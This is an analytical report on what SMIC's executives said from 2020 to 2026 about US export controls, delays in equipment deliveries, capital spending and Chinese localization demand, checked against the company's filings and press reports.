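# What SMIC's executives have said about US export controls and localization

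## Who speaks for SMIC, and what they said about the Entity List

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) is the largest contract chipmaker in mainland China. It was founded in 2000, is based in Shanghai and works as a foundry, making chips to its customers' designs. Its shares trade in Hong Kong and, since July 2020, in Shanghai. SMIC's *Announcement of 2025 Annual Results* (2026) reports revenue of $9.33 billion and ranks the company second in the world among companies that do only foundry work.

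Chipmakers label each manufacturing process, or node, with a length in nanometers. A smaller number generally means a newer process that packs transistors more densely. Chipmakers use mature nodes, at 28 nanometers and above, for products such as power-management chips, microcontrollers and image sensors. The main processors in phones and AI servers are made on advanced nodes, at 16 nanometers and below. SMIC's executives usually divide their business by transistor type instead. SMIC uses FinFETs, transistors with a raised fin, at 14 nanometers and below, so "non-FinFET" on its earnings calls means the mature nodes.

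Since 2020 SMIC has worked under US export restrictions, chiefly the Entity List. Suppliers need a license to send specified US goods and technology to organizations on this Commerce Department list. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, handles the applications. A legal alert on JD Supra explains that to list a company, officials need reasonable cause to believe that it acts, or may act, against US national security or foreign policy interests. This standard doesn't require proof of wrongdoing. SMIC has consistently denied doing any military business.

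### Speakers and channels

SMIC has two co-chief executives, Zhao Haijun and Liang Mong-song, but the public hears almost only from Zhao. He discusses the business and answers analysts' questions on the quarterly earnings calls, which a finance executive also joins. In 2021 that executive was Gao Yonggang, the chief financial officer, who by the spring of 2022 was joining the calls as chairman. On the call for the third quarter of 2025 it was Wu Junfeng, according to the speaker list in Futu's *SMIC 2025 Q3 Earnings Live Broadcast* (2025). The company also makes statements in stock-exchange filings, results releases, annual reports and records of its meetings with investors.

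On the calls, Zhao gives his prepared remarks in Chinese while a colleague reads an English version. He then answers each question in the language it was asked in, Chinese or English. English quotations from his prepared remarks are therefore SMIC's translation, while his answers to English questions are in his own, sometimes rough, words.

Few public remarks can be attributed to Liang. He attended the call for the first quarter of 2022, but the host assigned the questions to Gao and Zhao. Alpha Spread's *Earnings Call Transcript* (2022) contains no remark under Liang's name, though it omits the Chinese answers and does not identify who gave them. GuruFocus' *Q1 2021 Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corp Earnings Call (Chinese, English) Transcript* (2021) lists Zhao and Gao as hosts of the May 2021 call, and Liang was not among the speakers on the third-quarter 2025 call. His name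 does appear on written comments in SMIC's results releases. For example, the release for the fourth quarter of 2020 includes a statement from both co-CEOs about capital expenditure and new capacity (SMIC, 2021), but it reads like company text and nothing in it can be traced to Liang in particular. The fullest account of his own views on US restrictions comes from a letter he did not intend to make public.

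### The listing and its license terms

The US government began restricting SMIC's supplies before it added the company to the Entity List. SMIC's *Annual Report 2020* says that BIS wrote to some of the company's suppliers in autumn 2020, classing SMIC as a "military end user" and requiring licenses for certain US equipment, parts and raw materials. On 3 December, the Defense Department put SMIC on a list of alleged Chinese military companies, which restricted American investors. BIS added SMIC to the Entity List on 18 December. The law firm Hughes Hubbard counted SMIC and ten affiliates among the new entries.

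From that day, suppliers needed a license to send SMIC anything covered by US export rules, and BIS judged applications by two standards. It applied a "presumption of denial" to items "uniquely required" for production at 10 nanometers and below, including extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest chip patterns. It reviewed everything else case by case, as the law firm Hogan Lovells explained. Under a presumption of denial, an applicant will probably lose unless it can make a strong case that the sale does no harm to US national security, according to another law firm, Faegre Drinker (2020).

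These terms were mild compared with that day's other listings, most of which carried a presumption of denial for every item. The word "uniquely" also narrowed the restriction. On a plain reading, a machine that can work on both 28-nanometer and 7-nanometer lines is not uniquely required for the 7-nanometer line, so an application to ship it would go to case-by-case review. On a press call quoted by Export Compliance Daily (2020), a Commerce Department official called the 10-nanometer limit a "forward-looking technology redline" and said that SMIC was mostly producing at older nodes and would need US tools to get below that limit.

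SMIC responded on 20 December with a filing to the Hong Kong exchange. Its preliminary assessment was that being added to the Entity List would have no material adverse effect on its short-term operations and finances, but would have one on research and on building capacity at 10 nanometers and below. A Chinese summary, uSMART's *中芯國際(688981.SH):被納入實體清單對公司短期內運營及財務狀況無重大不利影響* (2020), also includes a warning that the listing might limit SMIC's foundry services for "some special customers". SMIC thus expected serious harm in the area US officials had targeted. It did not quantify the harm or say how long the short term would last.

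### Liang's leaked letter

Three days before the listing, Liang had tried to resign. On 15 December SMIC's board appointed Chiang Shang-yi, a former research chief of the Taiwanese foundry TSMC, as vice-chairman. A leaked resignation letter in Liang's name then spread online, and the South China Morning Post reported that several Chinese media outlets had seen it. According to the Bloomberg story in Fortune's *Shares of China's chief chipmaker plunge after co-CEO departs without warning* (2020), SMIC was still trying to reach Liang while the letter circulated. KrASIA's *SMIC co-CEO Liang Mongsong departs as the company hires former TSMC exec* cites a filing in which SMIC acknowledged that its board knew he intended to resign. SMIC did not confirm the letter's technical claims in that filing.

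According to Wccftech's *SMIC & Chinese Pursuit of Latest 5nm Chip Process Will Be Gutted*, Liang's letter credited his time at SMIC, which began in 2017, with the company's advance from a 28-nanometer process to 7 nanometers. Work on 5 nanometers was waiting for EUV machines. eeNews Europe reported that Liang also described US pressure as a threat to SMIC's advanced technology, though most of what it quoted concerns the appointment. "I deeply feel that I am no longer respected and trusted," he reportedly wrote.

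He was defending his standing and had reason to present his achievements favorably, but SMIC's 2020 annual report supports part of his account. In it, SMIC wrote that its second-generation FinFET process had entered risk production, the trial output that comes before mass production. The report's table of research projects gives no nanometer figure for that process, but trade reporters were calling it "nearly" 7 nanometers.

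In the letter, if it is genuine, Liang put the practical limit at a more advanced node than SMIC did in its own filing five days later. SMIC predicted serious harm to everything at 10 nanometers and below, while Liang treated 7 nanometers as something the company had already reached and EUV as the obstacle to the next step. Analysts at the time were more pessimistic than either, telling Caixin Global (2020) that a future in older technologies looked all but certain. SMIC's later 7-nanometer production for Huawei fits Liang's account better.

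Verdict reported in 2021 that he had withdrawn the letter and would remain co-CEO after a further management shake-up, in which Chiang left.

### Zhao's calls of February and May 2021

On 5 February 2021, SMIC held its first earnings call after the listing. It had just reported record revenue of $3.91 billion for 2020, up 25.4 percent, but forecast growth for 2021 only in the mid to high single digits. Zhao blamed the sanctions for the slower growth, saying through an interpreter, "Without these influences, SMIC could have maintained last year's rapid growth momentum" (Alpha Spread, *Earnings Call Transcript*).

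Zhao also said that SMIC's lines for mature technologies were "fully loaded" and could not meet demand. Reuters, in a story in The Star, applied the phrase too broadly, to SMIC's plants generally. SMIC had also installed capacity for 15,000 FinFET wafers a month (a wafer is the silicon disc on which a foundry makes chips), and Zhao said that utilization of that capacity had been relatively low since the previous quarter.

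SMIC's mature lines were already full, so sanctions could limit growth there mainly by delaying new machines. SMIC planned to add monthly capacity of 10,000 12-inch wafers and at least 45,000 8-inch wafers during 2021. Zhao warned that equipment now took longer to procure and that most of it would not be in place until the second half of the year, too late to add much revenue. Export licenses were one reason for the delay, and the pandemic was another. In the risk section of its annual report, SMIC blamed longer delivery times on the shortage of flights and freight. It is not possible to tell from Zhao's remarks how much of the delay each caused.

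The idle FinFET lines were a result of US export controls, but not of SMIC's own listing. Chips at 14 and 28 nanometers fell from 14.6 percent of sales to 5 percent in a single quarter. Global Times read this as a sign of the blacklist's impact, but SMIC joined the Entity List with less than two weeks of that quarter left. Zhao told an analyst that SMIC had lost one of its biggest customers and spent the quarter switching to other products. Pan identified the customer as Huawei in *Chinese chip foundry SMIC sees no exodus of customers*. SMIC lost Huawei because of a separate set of US rules, revised in May and August 2020, under which foundries need a license to use certain US equipment and technology to make chips for certain customers.

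Zhao said on the same call that other customers were staying, though some had voiced concern about supply. He explained that foundries everywhere were short of capacity and that "our customers, like us, can't really change their suppliers right away."

Gao said the year's forecast assumed that the restrictions would not significantly disrupt operations. At least one report omitted this condition. A subheading in Chen's *Chinese chipmaker SMIC posts revenue growth, but stock plunges* has the company stating as fact that the restrictions had caused no significant disruption.

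By the next call, on 14 May 2021, the chip shortage had let SMIC raise its prices, and it expected second-quarter revenue to be up to 40 percent higher than a year earlier. Zhao still said that SMIC could not make enough chips and that its place on the Entity List had created "a lot of uncertainties in operational continuity", according to the Nikkei Asia report *Top China chipmaker SMIC says sales to grow despite US sanctions* (KrASIA, 2021). He saw higher risks for the development of advanced production. He was more hopeful about licenses than in February, saying "the progress is much better than we saw from three months ago."

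Zhao gave one example of a possible delay. In March, SMIC and the Shenzhen government had agreed on a $2.35 billion project in the city, with a planned capacity of 40,000 wafers a month and production from 2022. Zhao said the shell of the plant was complete, but US restrictions could delay the equipment still to come. He did not report any refused license. South China Morning Post's *US-China tech war* (2021) led with his warning about the equipment.

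SMIC was still cautious in May 2021, when Gao declined to revise the annual forecast although he expected to beat it. With the second-quarter results, SMIC raised its targets for revenue growth and gross margin to about 30 percent, but repeated that the Entity List still affected the company. Revenue for 2021 was $5.44 billion, 39 percent more than in 2020, and the gross margin was about 31 percent.

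The February forecast was far too low, which shows that the "uncertainty" SMIC's executives spoke of in 2021 was a danger to supply that had not yet cut into sales of mature chips. The December filing had predicted this for the short term. Zhao may still be right that sanctions held SMIC back, since with more machines it might have sold even more during the shortage.

### The risk language, five years apart

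SMIC's annual reports cover the same subject each spring in legal language. The report for 2020 came out in March 2021, between the two calls, and the report for 2025 came out in March 2026.

| Subject | Report for 2020 | Report for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Headings for the risk | "Trade friction" and "adjustment of U.S. export control policies" | "Geopolitics" |
| License terms in the risk section | Licenses for all items under US rules; presumption of denial at 10 nanometers and below, including EUV | None; a sentence on the 2020 listing and the 2024 "Footnote 5" listing of some affiliates |
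| Supplies at risk | Equipment, raw materials, parts and accessories | Equipment, raw materials, parts, software and service support |
| Source of the controls | Mainly the United States | The United States and "other countries/regions" |
| Chairman's letter | Names the Entity List and the extra costs it caused | Refers to a "complex and volatile external environment" |

"Footnote 5" is a marking on the Entity List that extends US license requirements to certain chipmaking equipment produced abroad. The newer report explains the law in less detail but names more things that SMIC depends on. The addition of service support matters because a foundry needs its suppliers' engineers to keep complex machines running. The US rules of October 2022, which came between the two reports, restricted help from American personnel as well as equipment. The forward-looking statement in SMIC's *Interim Report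 2026* (2026) still lists shortages of equipment, parts, software and service support among the risks.

The chairman's letter, by contrast, has said less about the Entity List over time. In March 2021 Zhou Zixue told shareholders that the list and other restrictions had forced SMIC to change its mix of customers and capacity, and that equipment would take longer to arrive. Five years later the letter from Liu Xunfeng, by then the chairman, does not mention the list, although the pages after it show that the risk remained. By then SMIC had more than doubled its revenue, and shareholders already knew about the listing.

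SMIC's directors accept joint legal responsibility for the truth and completeness of the annual report, which makes its statements about the past, such as the extra costs of 2020, more credible. The risk factors mostly describe what may happen. Omitting a risk is more dangerous for a company than listing too many, and much of the wording is repeated from year to year. The warning about shortages is therefore weak evidence that SMIC ran short of anything. A change in the wording is better evidence, because someone had a reason to make it.

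Zhao's answers on a call have less legal weight than a filing, and SMIC opens each call with a reminder that forecasts are not guarantees. He also has several audiences to consider, including customers who might leave and, in 2021, US officials who were reviewing his suppliers' license applications. But analysts can press him where a filing is vague. In February 2021, Randy Abrams of Credit Suisse asked whether SMIC had the licenses to add capacity and clear bottlenecks on its mature lines, or still needed some of them. "Yes, that's true. We need the licenses," Zhao replied. In its annual report that March, SMIC wrote of "uncertainty" over supplies that needed licenses and of its efforts to promote license applications, but did not say whether the licenses for its mature lines had been granted.

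## Equipment supply under the controls, from 2022 to 2026

On 7 October 2022, BIS tightened the rules on SMIC's equipment supply. The Entity List terms were strictest for items "uniquely required" at the most advanced nodes. The new rules instead depended on a machine's destination, and exporters needed a license before shipping to plants in China that make advanced chips, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Chipmaker SMIC Predicts Quarterly Revenue Drop Following US Export Controls*.

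For processors and other logic chips, the advanced category covered production at 16 nanometers and below, which included SMIC's FinFET lines. A supplier that knew its goods were going to a plant making advanced chips needed a license for anything covered by US export rules, including spare parts. If the plant was Chinese-owned, BIS would presume denial. BIS might previously have approved a general-purpose machine after case-by-case review under the Entity List, but it would now probably refuse a license if the machine was meant for an advanced line.

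The rules also required US citizens, permanent residents and companies to get a license to support production at an advanced plant in China, even if the machines and parts involved were not American. This threatened the service that SMIC gets from toolmakers' engineers. According to Appuals' *SMIC Remains Hopeful For Long Term Growth, Achieves Optimistic Financial Figures*, Zhao told investors that November that the company's talent reserve was in its best condition, but this concerned SMIC's own staff and did not settle whether outside engineers could still come.

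### The "adverse impact" statement

SMIC published its first assessment of the rules with its third-quarter results on 10 November 2022. SMIC (2022) wrote that, on a "preliminary interpretation", the rules had "an adverse impact on our production and operation". It was still clarifying some definitions with suppliers and working out the effect on the company. Zhao repeated this prepared wording on the earnings call. According to *Chinese chipmaker SMIC warns of impact from U.S. export controls* (Horwitz, 2022), Zhao added that it was too soon to forecast the precise effect.

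In its December 2020 filing, SMIC had expected serious harm only in advanced technology. The new statement had no such limit, perhaps because SMIC did not yet know how far the rules reached.

Zhao also said that SMIC's technology and current expansion plans did not violate the US rules, according to Bloomberg's *China Top Chipmaker Misses Earnings Estimates as Sanctions Bite* (2022). But SMIC could comply fully and still not get its machines, because the rules governed what suppliers and US persons could provide.

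The first harm SMIC reported from the controls was to its orders. It forecast that fourth-quarter revenue would fall by 13 to 15 percent because demand for phones and consumer electronics was weak and some customers needed time to interpret the rules. It did not blame a lack of equipment, and it had spare capacity. Utilization had dropped from 97.1 to 92.1 percent in a quarter, while monthly capacity had grown by about 32,000 wafers (in 8-inch equivalents).

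### Early purchases and missing machines

In the same release, SMIC raised its planned capital expenditure for 2022 from $5.0 billion to $6.6 billion, mainly to prepay for equipment with long delivery times. Zhao told investors that longer waits meant bigger down payments.

DIGITIMES accepted SMIC's explanation that it wanted to keep its expansion on schedule. But the research firm TrendForce, cited in TelecomLead's *SMIC raises capital expenditure to $6.6 billion*, thought SMIC was speeding up purchases for new plants in Shenzhen, Beijing and Shanghai to reduce its exposure to export controls.

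The timing fits TrendForce's reading. SMIC announced the increase five weeks after the new rules, when its sales were about to fall and its existing lines had spare capacity. But it had already committed to the new plants, and ordering machines late would have delayed them regardless of US policy. SMIC may well have had both reasons for the increase.

In February 2023 SMIC said that late "bottleneck equipment" would delay mass production at its new Beijing plant by one or two quarters. The term describes a machine's place in the production line and does not explain why the equipment was late. On the November 2025 call, Zhao said more generally that most of a line's equipment can arrive without adding any capacity, because the line cannot run until the last few critical machines are in place (Futu).

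US controls did not stop SMIC from investing heavily. *是时候重估中芯国际了* (Eastland, 2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, lists SMIC's yearly additions to construction in progress, the accounting category for plants and machines not yet in use. They grew from $6.8 billion in 2022 to $7.5 billion in 2023, dipped to $7.3 billion in 2024 and reached $8.1 billion in 2025. These totals do not show whether SMIC got the machines it most wanted, since they would be much the same if it had bought mature-node tools or brought later purchases forward.

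BIS tightened the equipment rules again on 2 December 2024, adding controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and giving some SMIC affiliates a Footnote 5 designation, which extends US controls to machines built abroad. BIS exempted shipments from Japan and the Netherlands, which have their own controls, so the change mattered most for machines from countries such as Singapore and Malaysia, where American toolmakers have factories.

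### Problems with new machines and licenses in 2025

In May 2025, Zhao said SMIC had found performance faults in new equipment during validation, the testing a machine goes through in the customer's factory before regular production. He said the faults had contributed to a drop in yield, the share of chips that work. In November, he said the production fluctuations of the second quarter were over.

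Export controls could make such problems more likely if a foundry has to buy its second choice of machine or cannot get help from the maker's engineers. Zhao's explanation in May does not show that either happened.

Zhao was much more direct about licenses on the November call. Wang Ziyuan of CITIC Securities asked about capital expenditure, which had risen by 27 percent in the third quarter. Pan and Goh, in *China's Top Contract Chipmaker Sees Strong Q3 Growth, Profits*, report an increase from $1.88 billion to $2.4 billion. Zhao replied that "geopolitical licensing issues" had put many purchases on hold. He said the equipment had been ready to ship except for the final export license, which had now been granted. He expected policy to remain predictable at least until the end of 2026.

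Futu's transcript is computer-generated and contains obvious errors, such as giving $57 billion for equipment instead of $5.7 billion. Its exact wording is unreliable, but the meaning of the answer is clear. Zhao, who had warned in 2021 that licenses might delay machines, was now saying that they had. He did not name the machines or the government that had held them up.

The spending figures are consistent with what he said. SMIC spent $5.7 billion in the first three quarters of 2025 and, by Eastland's count, $8.1 billion in the full year, so it spent about $2.4 billion in the fourth quarter. The high spending lasted for at least two quarters after the licenses were granted.

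On the same call, Orient Securities analyst Kuai Jian asked about ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, which expected its sales in China to fall sharply in 2026. Zhao predicted that Chinese chipmakers' expansion would nonetheless speed up. He explained that lithography machines have long delivery times, so a company may order them first and buy the rest of the production line's equipment later. Companies might have ordered some of the machines for 2026 one or two years before, he said.

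### Domestic equipment

Chinese-built machines are an obvious alternative when foreign ones need licenses. Zhao's repeated references to domestic substitution on the November 2025 call were about Chinese chips replacing foreign chips, not equipment. None of the five analysts who asked questions mentioned domestic equipment.

The Yicai article *半导体设备企业三季报* (张, 2026) cites analysts at the industry association SEMI, who find that Chinese chip factories are deliberately buying a larger share of their equipment from domestic suppliers. AMEC, which makes etching and deposition machines, had orders worth more than 18 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, with deliveries scheduled into the first half of 2027. Another toolmaker, Piotech, has said it usually delivers within three to six months of an order.

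After a machine is delivered, validation at the customer's factory typically takes between three and 24 months, according to 张. A foundry that replaces a proven foreign machine with a new Chinese one may therefore not get it into production any sooner, even if it arrives earlier.

Chinese toolmakers also have supply problems. NAURA, one of the largest, warned that shortages of certain materials were putting pressure on some deliveries. Li (2026), in *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027*, reports that component shortages could delay the industry's record orders. The 2022 rules are one possible cause, since they also require licenses for supplying parts to makers of certain chip equipment in China. Global demand for the same parts is another possible cause. None of these figures are specific to SMIC, so they do not show how far the company has moved to domestic equipment.

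### The November 2026 account

On 13 November 2026, Zhao told investors that equipment delivery times had lengthened considerably. Popular machines generally took 16 to 24 months, and some scarce ones took longer, according to the financial daily 证券时报's *中芯国际：明年算力相关芯片供给仍偏紧张* (2026). Some equipment due in 2026 would not arrive until 2027. These delays had kept SMIC's capital expenditure below plan in each quarter of the year.

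The latest quarter showed the largest drop. SMIC spent $1.094 billion, down from $1.836 billion in the second quarter, as 凤凰网财经's *中芯国际2026年第三季度业绩成色如何？* (2026) reports.

On the earnings call reported in 东方财富网's *直击中芯国际业绩会* (2026), Zhao said delivery times kept growing because demand across the industry was very large and panic was leading companies to buy early. This affected all the machines SMIC had expected in 2026, he said, and some delivery dates remained uncertain. He added that the main types of process equipment were becoming more expensive and that SMIC intended to share the cost with its customers. A few days later, SMIC gave the same explanation in a record of its investor meetings, saying that equipment was in short supply worldwide and that some deliveries would move to the following year, according to 每日经济新闻's *中芯国际：车规芯片订单需求自下半年开始明显提升* (2026).

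In none of these accounts does Zhao mention export licenses, which he had blamed for delays only a year earlier.

He also said the late deliveries would not, for now, prevent SMIC from carrying out its 2026 expansion plan, though they might disrupt that year's spending. The company's figures are consistent with this.

| | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure | $2.4 billion | $1.84 billion | $1.09 billion |
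| Monthly capacity, in 8-inch equivalents | 1.023 million | 1.097 million | 1.117 million |
| Utilization rate | 95.8% | 93.7% | 97.3% |

SMIC's capacity grew by about 20,000 wafers a month in the third quarter of 2026 and by about 9 percent over the year. The company could add capacity while spending less because it was still bringing earlier purchases into use. At the end of 2025 it had $13.2 billion of construction in progress. A machine delayed from 2026 to 2027 therefore threatens later expansion more than it threatens the capacity SMIC promised for 2026.

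### Controls or the AI boom?

There is good evidence for the worldwide demand that Zhao described. SEMI put global shipments of chipmaking equipment at $40.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up 23 percent from a year earlier and the second consecutive quarterly record. It linked the growth to AI infrastructure in particular. The Chinese toolmakers AMEC and NAURA are also booked far ahead, even though SMIC does not need a US license to buy their finished machines. This suggests that the controls are not the only problem.

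But demand does not fully explain SMIC's position, since toolmakers were shipping more machines than ever and some buyers were receiving them. A shortage makes everyone wait, but buyers whose orders need export licenses may wait longer, and suppliers could prefer customers whose orders carry less legal risk. Zhao's delivery times are averages for popular equipment, not broken down by supplier or country. His figures of 16 to 24 months are much longer than the three to six months Piotech describes, which suggests that the worst delays involve imported machines, or at least types that few companies make.

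The panic is also hard to separate from the controls. Any chipmaker might order early because it fears a shortage, but Chinese chipmakers also fear that a license available today will not be available next year. When Zhao called policy predictable, he was looking ahead only to the end of 2026. If many of them ordered early for fear of losing licenses, US controls lengthened the queue even without blocking shipments. TrendForce had already suspected SMIC of buying out of this fear in 2022.

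The new US restrictions that BIS published on 16 November 2026, three days after the call, could not have delayed equipment due in the third quarter. According to 经济观察报's *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？* (2026), they deal with access to computing power abroad, exports of advanced chips and the foundries that make chips for Chinese designers.

The AI boom probably caused most of the general increase in delivery times, and the controls probably made the delays worse for SMIC by an unknown amount. Zhao said that licenses delayed equipment in 2025, but there is no comparable evidence for 2026.

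### Has SMIC's investment peaked?

Eastland reads the fall in spending differently, suggesting in the Huxiu commentary of 3 December 2026 that capital expenditure has "perhaps" passed its peak. He notes that third-quarter capital expenditure was less than half the figure a year earlier, but does not discuss the late deliveries.

His comparison exaggerates the change. Spending in the third quarter of 2025 was unusually high, partly because SMIC was receiving machines that had been waiting for licenses. Spending over the first three quarters fell by about a fifth, from $5.7 billion in 2025 to $4.5 billion in 2026. But the high 2025 figure doesn't explain the 40 percent drop between the second and third quarters of 2026.

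SMIC had little commercial reason to cut back. Its lines were so full that it slowed its own engineering and research wafers to make room for customers' orders, and Zhao expected wafers to remain very scarce in 2027. It could also afford to invest. Cash flow from operations had halved to $1.18 billion, but the company held $13.4 billion in cash and deposits, and its net debt was only 3.9 percent of equity. *中芯国际(688981)2026年三季度业绩点评* (付 and 王, 2026), from Everbright Securities, forecasts that the expansion will continue but lists tighter US controls among the risks.

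Zhao's 2026 explanation that longer delivery times had lowered capital expenditure is hard to reconcile with 2022, when they raised it because SMIC had to make larger down payments. Both can be true if SMIC pays a deposit when it orders a machine and the balance when the machine arrives. But if SMIC was also placing large new orders at rising prices, it should have been paying large new deposits, which would have partly offset the effect of late deliveries. The low third-quarter figure may mean that SMIC was ordering less, that it had paid its deposits earlier or that its suppliers had changed their terms.

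SMIC also invested $1.306 billion in associates (companies in which it has a significant but not a controlling stake), more than its own capital expenditure for the quarter. It did not disclose the recipients, and some of its associates are investment funds. If any of the money went into factories, the fall in capital expenditure overstates the fall in investment.

The spending figures for 2027 should help to decide between the two views. If Zhao is right, spending will recover as the postponed machines arrive. If it stays near $1 billion a quarter even after delivery times shorten, Eastland's explanation will be more plausible. SMIC's finance chief, Wu Junfeng, expects depreciation to rise again in 2027, but he attributes this to heavy spending in earlier years, so the rise would not show whether investment had already peaked.

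## Demand from Chinese customers and SMIC's capacity plans

SMIC's new capacity pays off only if customers fill it. Since 2024, Zhao's main reason for expecting this has been localization, the move of chip production for Chinese customers from foreign factories to Chinese ones. He presents localization as a result of the same geopolitical tensions that make it harder for SMIC to buy machines.

### From split supply chains to wafer orders

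Zhao said on the 9 August 2024 call that geopolitics had disrupted supply chains, and so "some customers had the opportunity to penetrate into the industrial [value] chain", according to Nikkei Asia's *SMIC says China's localization push is boosting chip demand* (2024).

SMIC can grow in a flat market when Chinese companies switch from foreign to Chinese chip suppliers. Suppose a Chinese appliance maker that has always bought its power chips from an American supplier switches to a Chinese designer. The designer has no factory, so it orders wafers from a foundry such as SMIC. SMIC gains an order even though the appliance maker buys no more chips than before.

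Zhao also said some foreign chip designers were building up inventory to protect their share of the Chinese market. Their orders were less likely to last.

SMIC's 12-inch lines were nearly full by then, and prices for the chips made on them were rising. Zhao spoke of rush orders, and utilization had risen from 80.2 to 85.2 percent in one quarter. But he expected the localization push to last only until the end of 2024, and customers were already cutting orders for chips used in televisions, smart speakers and phones.

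By November 2024 he was describing a longer-term target of winning about a third of the manufacturing orders moving to China. If a supplier decided to make a third of its chips there, SMIC would aim for a third of that, or a ninth of the supplier's production. The headline of DIGITIMES Asia's *SMIC aims to capture one-ninth of global chip market* (2024) describes a much larger target, which SMIC could reach this way only if chip companies everywhere moved a third of their production to China.

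Zhao said on the same call that some overseas customers had moved orders up to the second quarter, which lowered the overseas share of revenue in the third quarter. China's share can therefore rise just because foreign customers ordered early.

### Tariffs and stockpiling in 2025

In April 2025 the United States raised its tariffs on Chinese goods to 145 percent, and China raised its additional duties on American goods to 125 percent. Tariffs are separate from the export controls on SMIC's suppliers, but they can also lead Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips.

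On the May call, Zhao said that localization was still strengthening and that more foundry demand was returning to China. He also wanted to watch whether the rush to build inventory was using up future demand, according to GMT8 Press's *Zhao Haijun, CEO of SMIC* (2025).

In August Zhao said that the tariffs had not caused the "hard landing" SMIC had feared. Pan and Cash (2025) report in *China's SMIC says Trump tariffs did not cause expected 'hard landing'* that earlier rounds had raised overseas customers' costs by less than 10 percent. President Trump had just announced a tariff of about 100 percent on imported chips, with an exemption for companies that manufacture in the United States, which SMIC does not. Zhao expected the new tariff to matter even less, because companies had by then either stocked up for that year and the next or found other suppliers.

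SMIC's sales figures fit Zhao's account. American customers provided 12.9 percent of second-quarter revenue, slightly more than in the first quarter. But if customers were stocking up, as he said, some of those sales would otherwise have come in later quarters.

He expected capacity to stay tight until October because Chinese suppliers were replacing foreign ones in analog chips, Wi-Fi and Ethernet chips, and memory controllers. TrendForce's *SMIC Posts 29% Year-on-Year Jump in Q3 Profit* (2025) also cites his August remark that Chinese analog suppliers were quickly taking share from overseas rivals. Analog chips, which handle tasks such as fast charging and power management, are mostly made on mature nodes. US controls on chip sales to China mainly target advanced processors, so most Chinese companies could still buy foreign analog chips. Those that switched probably had other reasons, such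 as tariffs, price or fear of future restrictions.

On the November call, an analyst asked whether domestic replacement was behind SMIC's high utilization, and whether it would last through 2026. Zhao said it was one factor. He said SMIC's customers had won a larger share of the supply chain, which moved orders from other foundries to SMIC. He expected this shift to persist and grow, according to Dolphin Research's *SMIC (Minutes)* (2025).

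His second explanation was restocking. Some customers were holding extra chips in case tariffs or geopolitics brought sudden large orders. Industrial and automotive customers had run their inventories down for a long time and were rebuilding them to safe levels. Orders placed out of fear of restrictions may not be repeated once customers have enough stock.

In its annual report for 2025, SMIC also wrote of "more wafer foundry demand shifting back to domestic". China's share of its revenue rose only slightly, from 84.6 percent in 2024 to 85.6 percent in 2025. Sales to China grew by about 18 percent and sales to the rest of the world by about 9 percent.

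### AI support chips in 2026

China's share rose much faster in 2026, as the following figures from SMIC's results show.

| Quarter | Revenue | China's share | Utilization rate | Capital expenditure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | $2.21 billion | 84.1% | 92.5% | $1.88 billion |
| Q3 2025 | $2.38 billion | 86.2% | 95.8% | $2.4 billion |
| Q1 2026 | $2.51 billion | 88.9% | 93.1% | $1.56 billion |
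| Q2 2026 | $3.01 billion | 90.2% | 93.7% | $1.84 billion |
| Q3 2026 | $3.19 billion | 90.8% | 97.3% | $1.09 billion |

SMIC's sales to China rose 22 percent between the first and second quarters of 2026. On the August call, Zhao attributed this to demand for AI support chips, "the return of overseas orders" and stronger localized manufacturing, according to Global Times' *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (2026). AI support chips are power-management, specialty memory and controller chips that work alongside AI processors. Foundries make most of them on mature nodes, where SMIC does most of its business.

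The "overseas orders" were probably orders that Chinese companies had previously placed with foreign foundries, in which case Zhao counted localization twice under different names. Gasgoo's *SMIC Q2 China Revenue Surges 22%!* (2026) connects the orders with China's push for supply-chain autonomy, and SMIC's sales to American customers rose by only about $13 million that quarter.

Customers were also still stockpiling. Gasgoo reports that they bought ahead even though the markets for phones, consumer electronics and connected devices were weak. SMIC's revenue from each of these markets rose by between 8 and 16 percent from the previous quarter.

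In November Zhao said the main reason for another record quarter was that demand for AI support chips had grown faster than expected (张, 2026, *AI拉动中芯、华虹业绩，四季度量价齐升趋势有望延续*). But when he discussed SMIC's markets one by one, he gave more credit to localization. He said overall demand for computers and tablets, industrial and automotive products, and connected devices had hardly changed, but SMIC's revenue from them had risen by 26, 26 and 18 percent respectively in a quarter because of localization and manufacturing processes the company had prepared in advance (IT之家, 2026, *中芯国际赵海军：智能手机和消费电子需求仍较为疲弱，本土化切换带动三领域增长*).

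This is Zhao's most specific claim for localization, because he separates SMIC's growth from the market's growth. Based on the revenue shares SMIC publishes, wafer revenue from these three markets rose by about $270 million over the quarter, while revenue from phones and consumer electronics fell.

Both explanations can be true. When a Chinese designer's power chip replaces a foreign one in an AI server, SMIC gains an order because of both localization and the AI boom, and Zhao can attribute it to either.

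SMIC's stock-exchange filing for the quarter does not help to choose between them. The company attributed its higher profit to more wafers sold, higher utilization and a different product mix, according to 文 (2026), in *大赚28.5亿元！中芯国际，最新季度业绩公布*. Those are the accounting reasons for the profit, and any source of new orders could have produced them.

### Sales to China in the third quarters of 2025 and 2026

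Comparing two third quarters shows roughly how much SMIC's Chinese business has grown. Multiplying each quarter's revenue by the regional shares in 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026) gives approximate sales for each region.

| Region | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | $2.05 billion | $2.90 billion | +41% |
| America | $0.26 billion | $0.25 billion | −3% |
| Eurasia | $0.07 billion | $0.04 billion | −38% |
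| Total | $2.38 billion | $3.19 billion | +34% |

SMIC's sales to China grew by about $840 million, more than its total sales growth of $808 million, because sales elsewhere fell from about $330 million to about $290 million. Most of that fall was in Eurasia.

SMIC's regional revenue totals could understate or overstate localization. In its second-quarter release, SMIC (2026) divided revenue among China, America and Eurasia without explaining how it assigns customers to regions. If it goes by headquarters, an American designer that moves production to SMIC to serve Chinese buyers counts under America, although the order has moved to China. If it goes by delivery address, foreign designers' chips may count under China, because SMIC sends some finished wafers directly to the packaging plants its customers choose.

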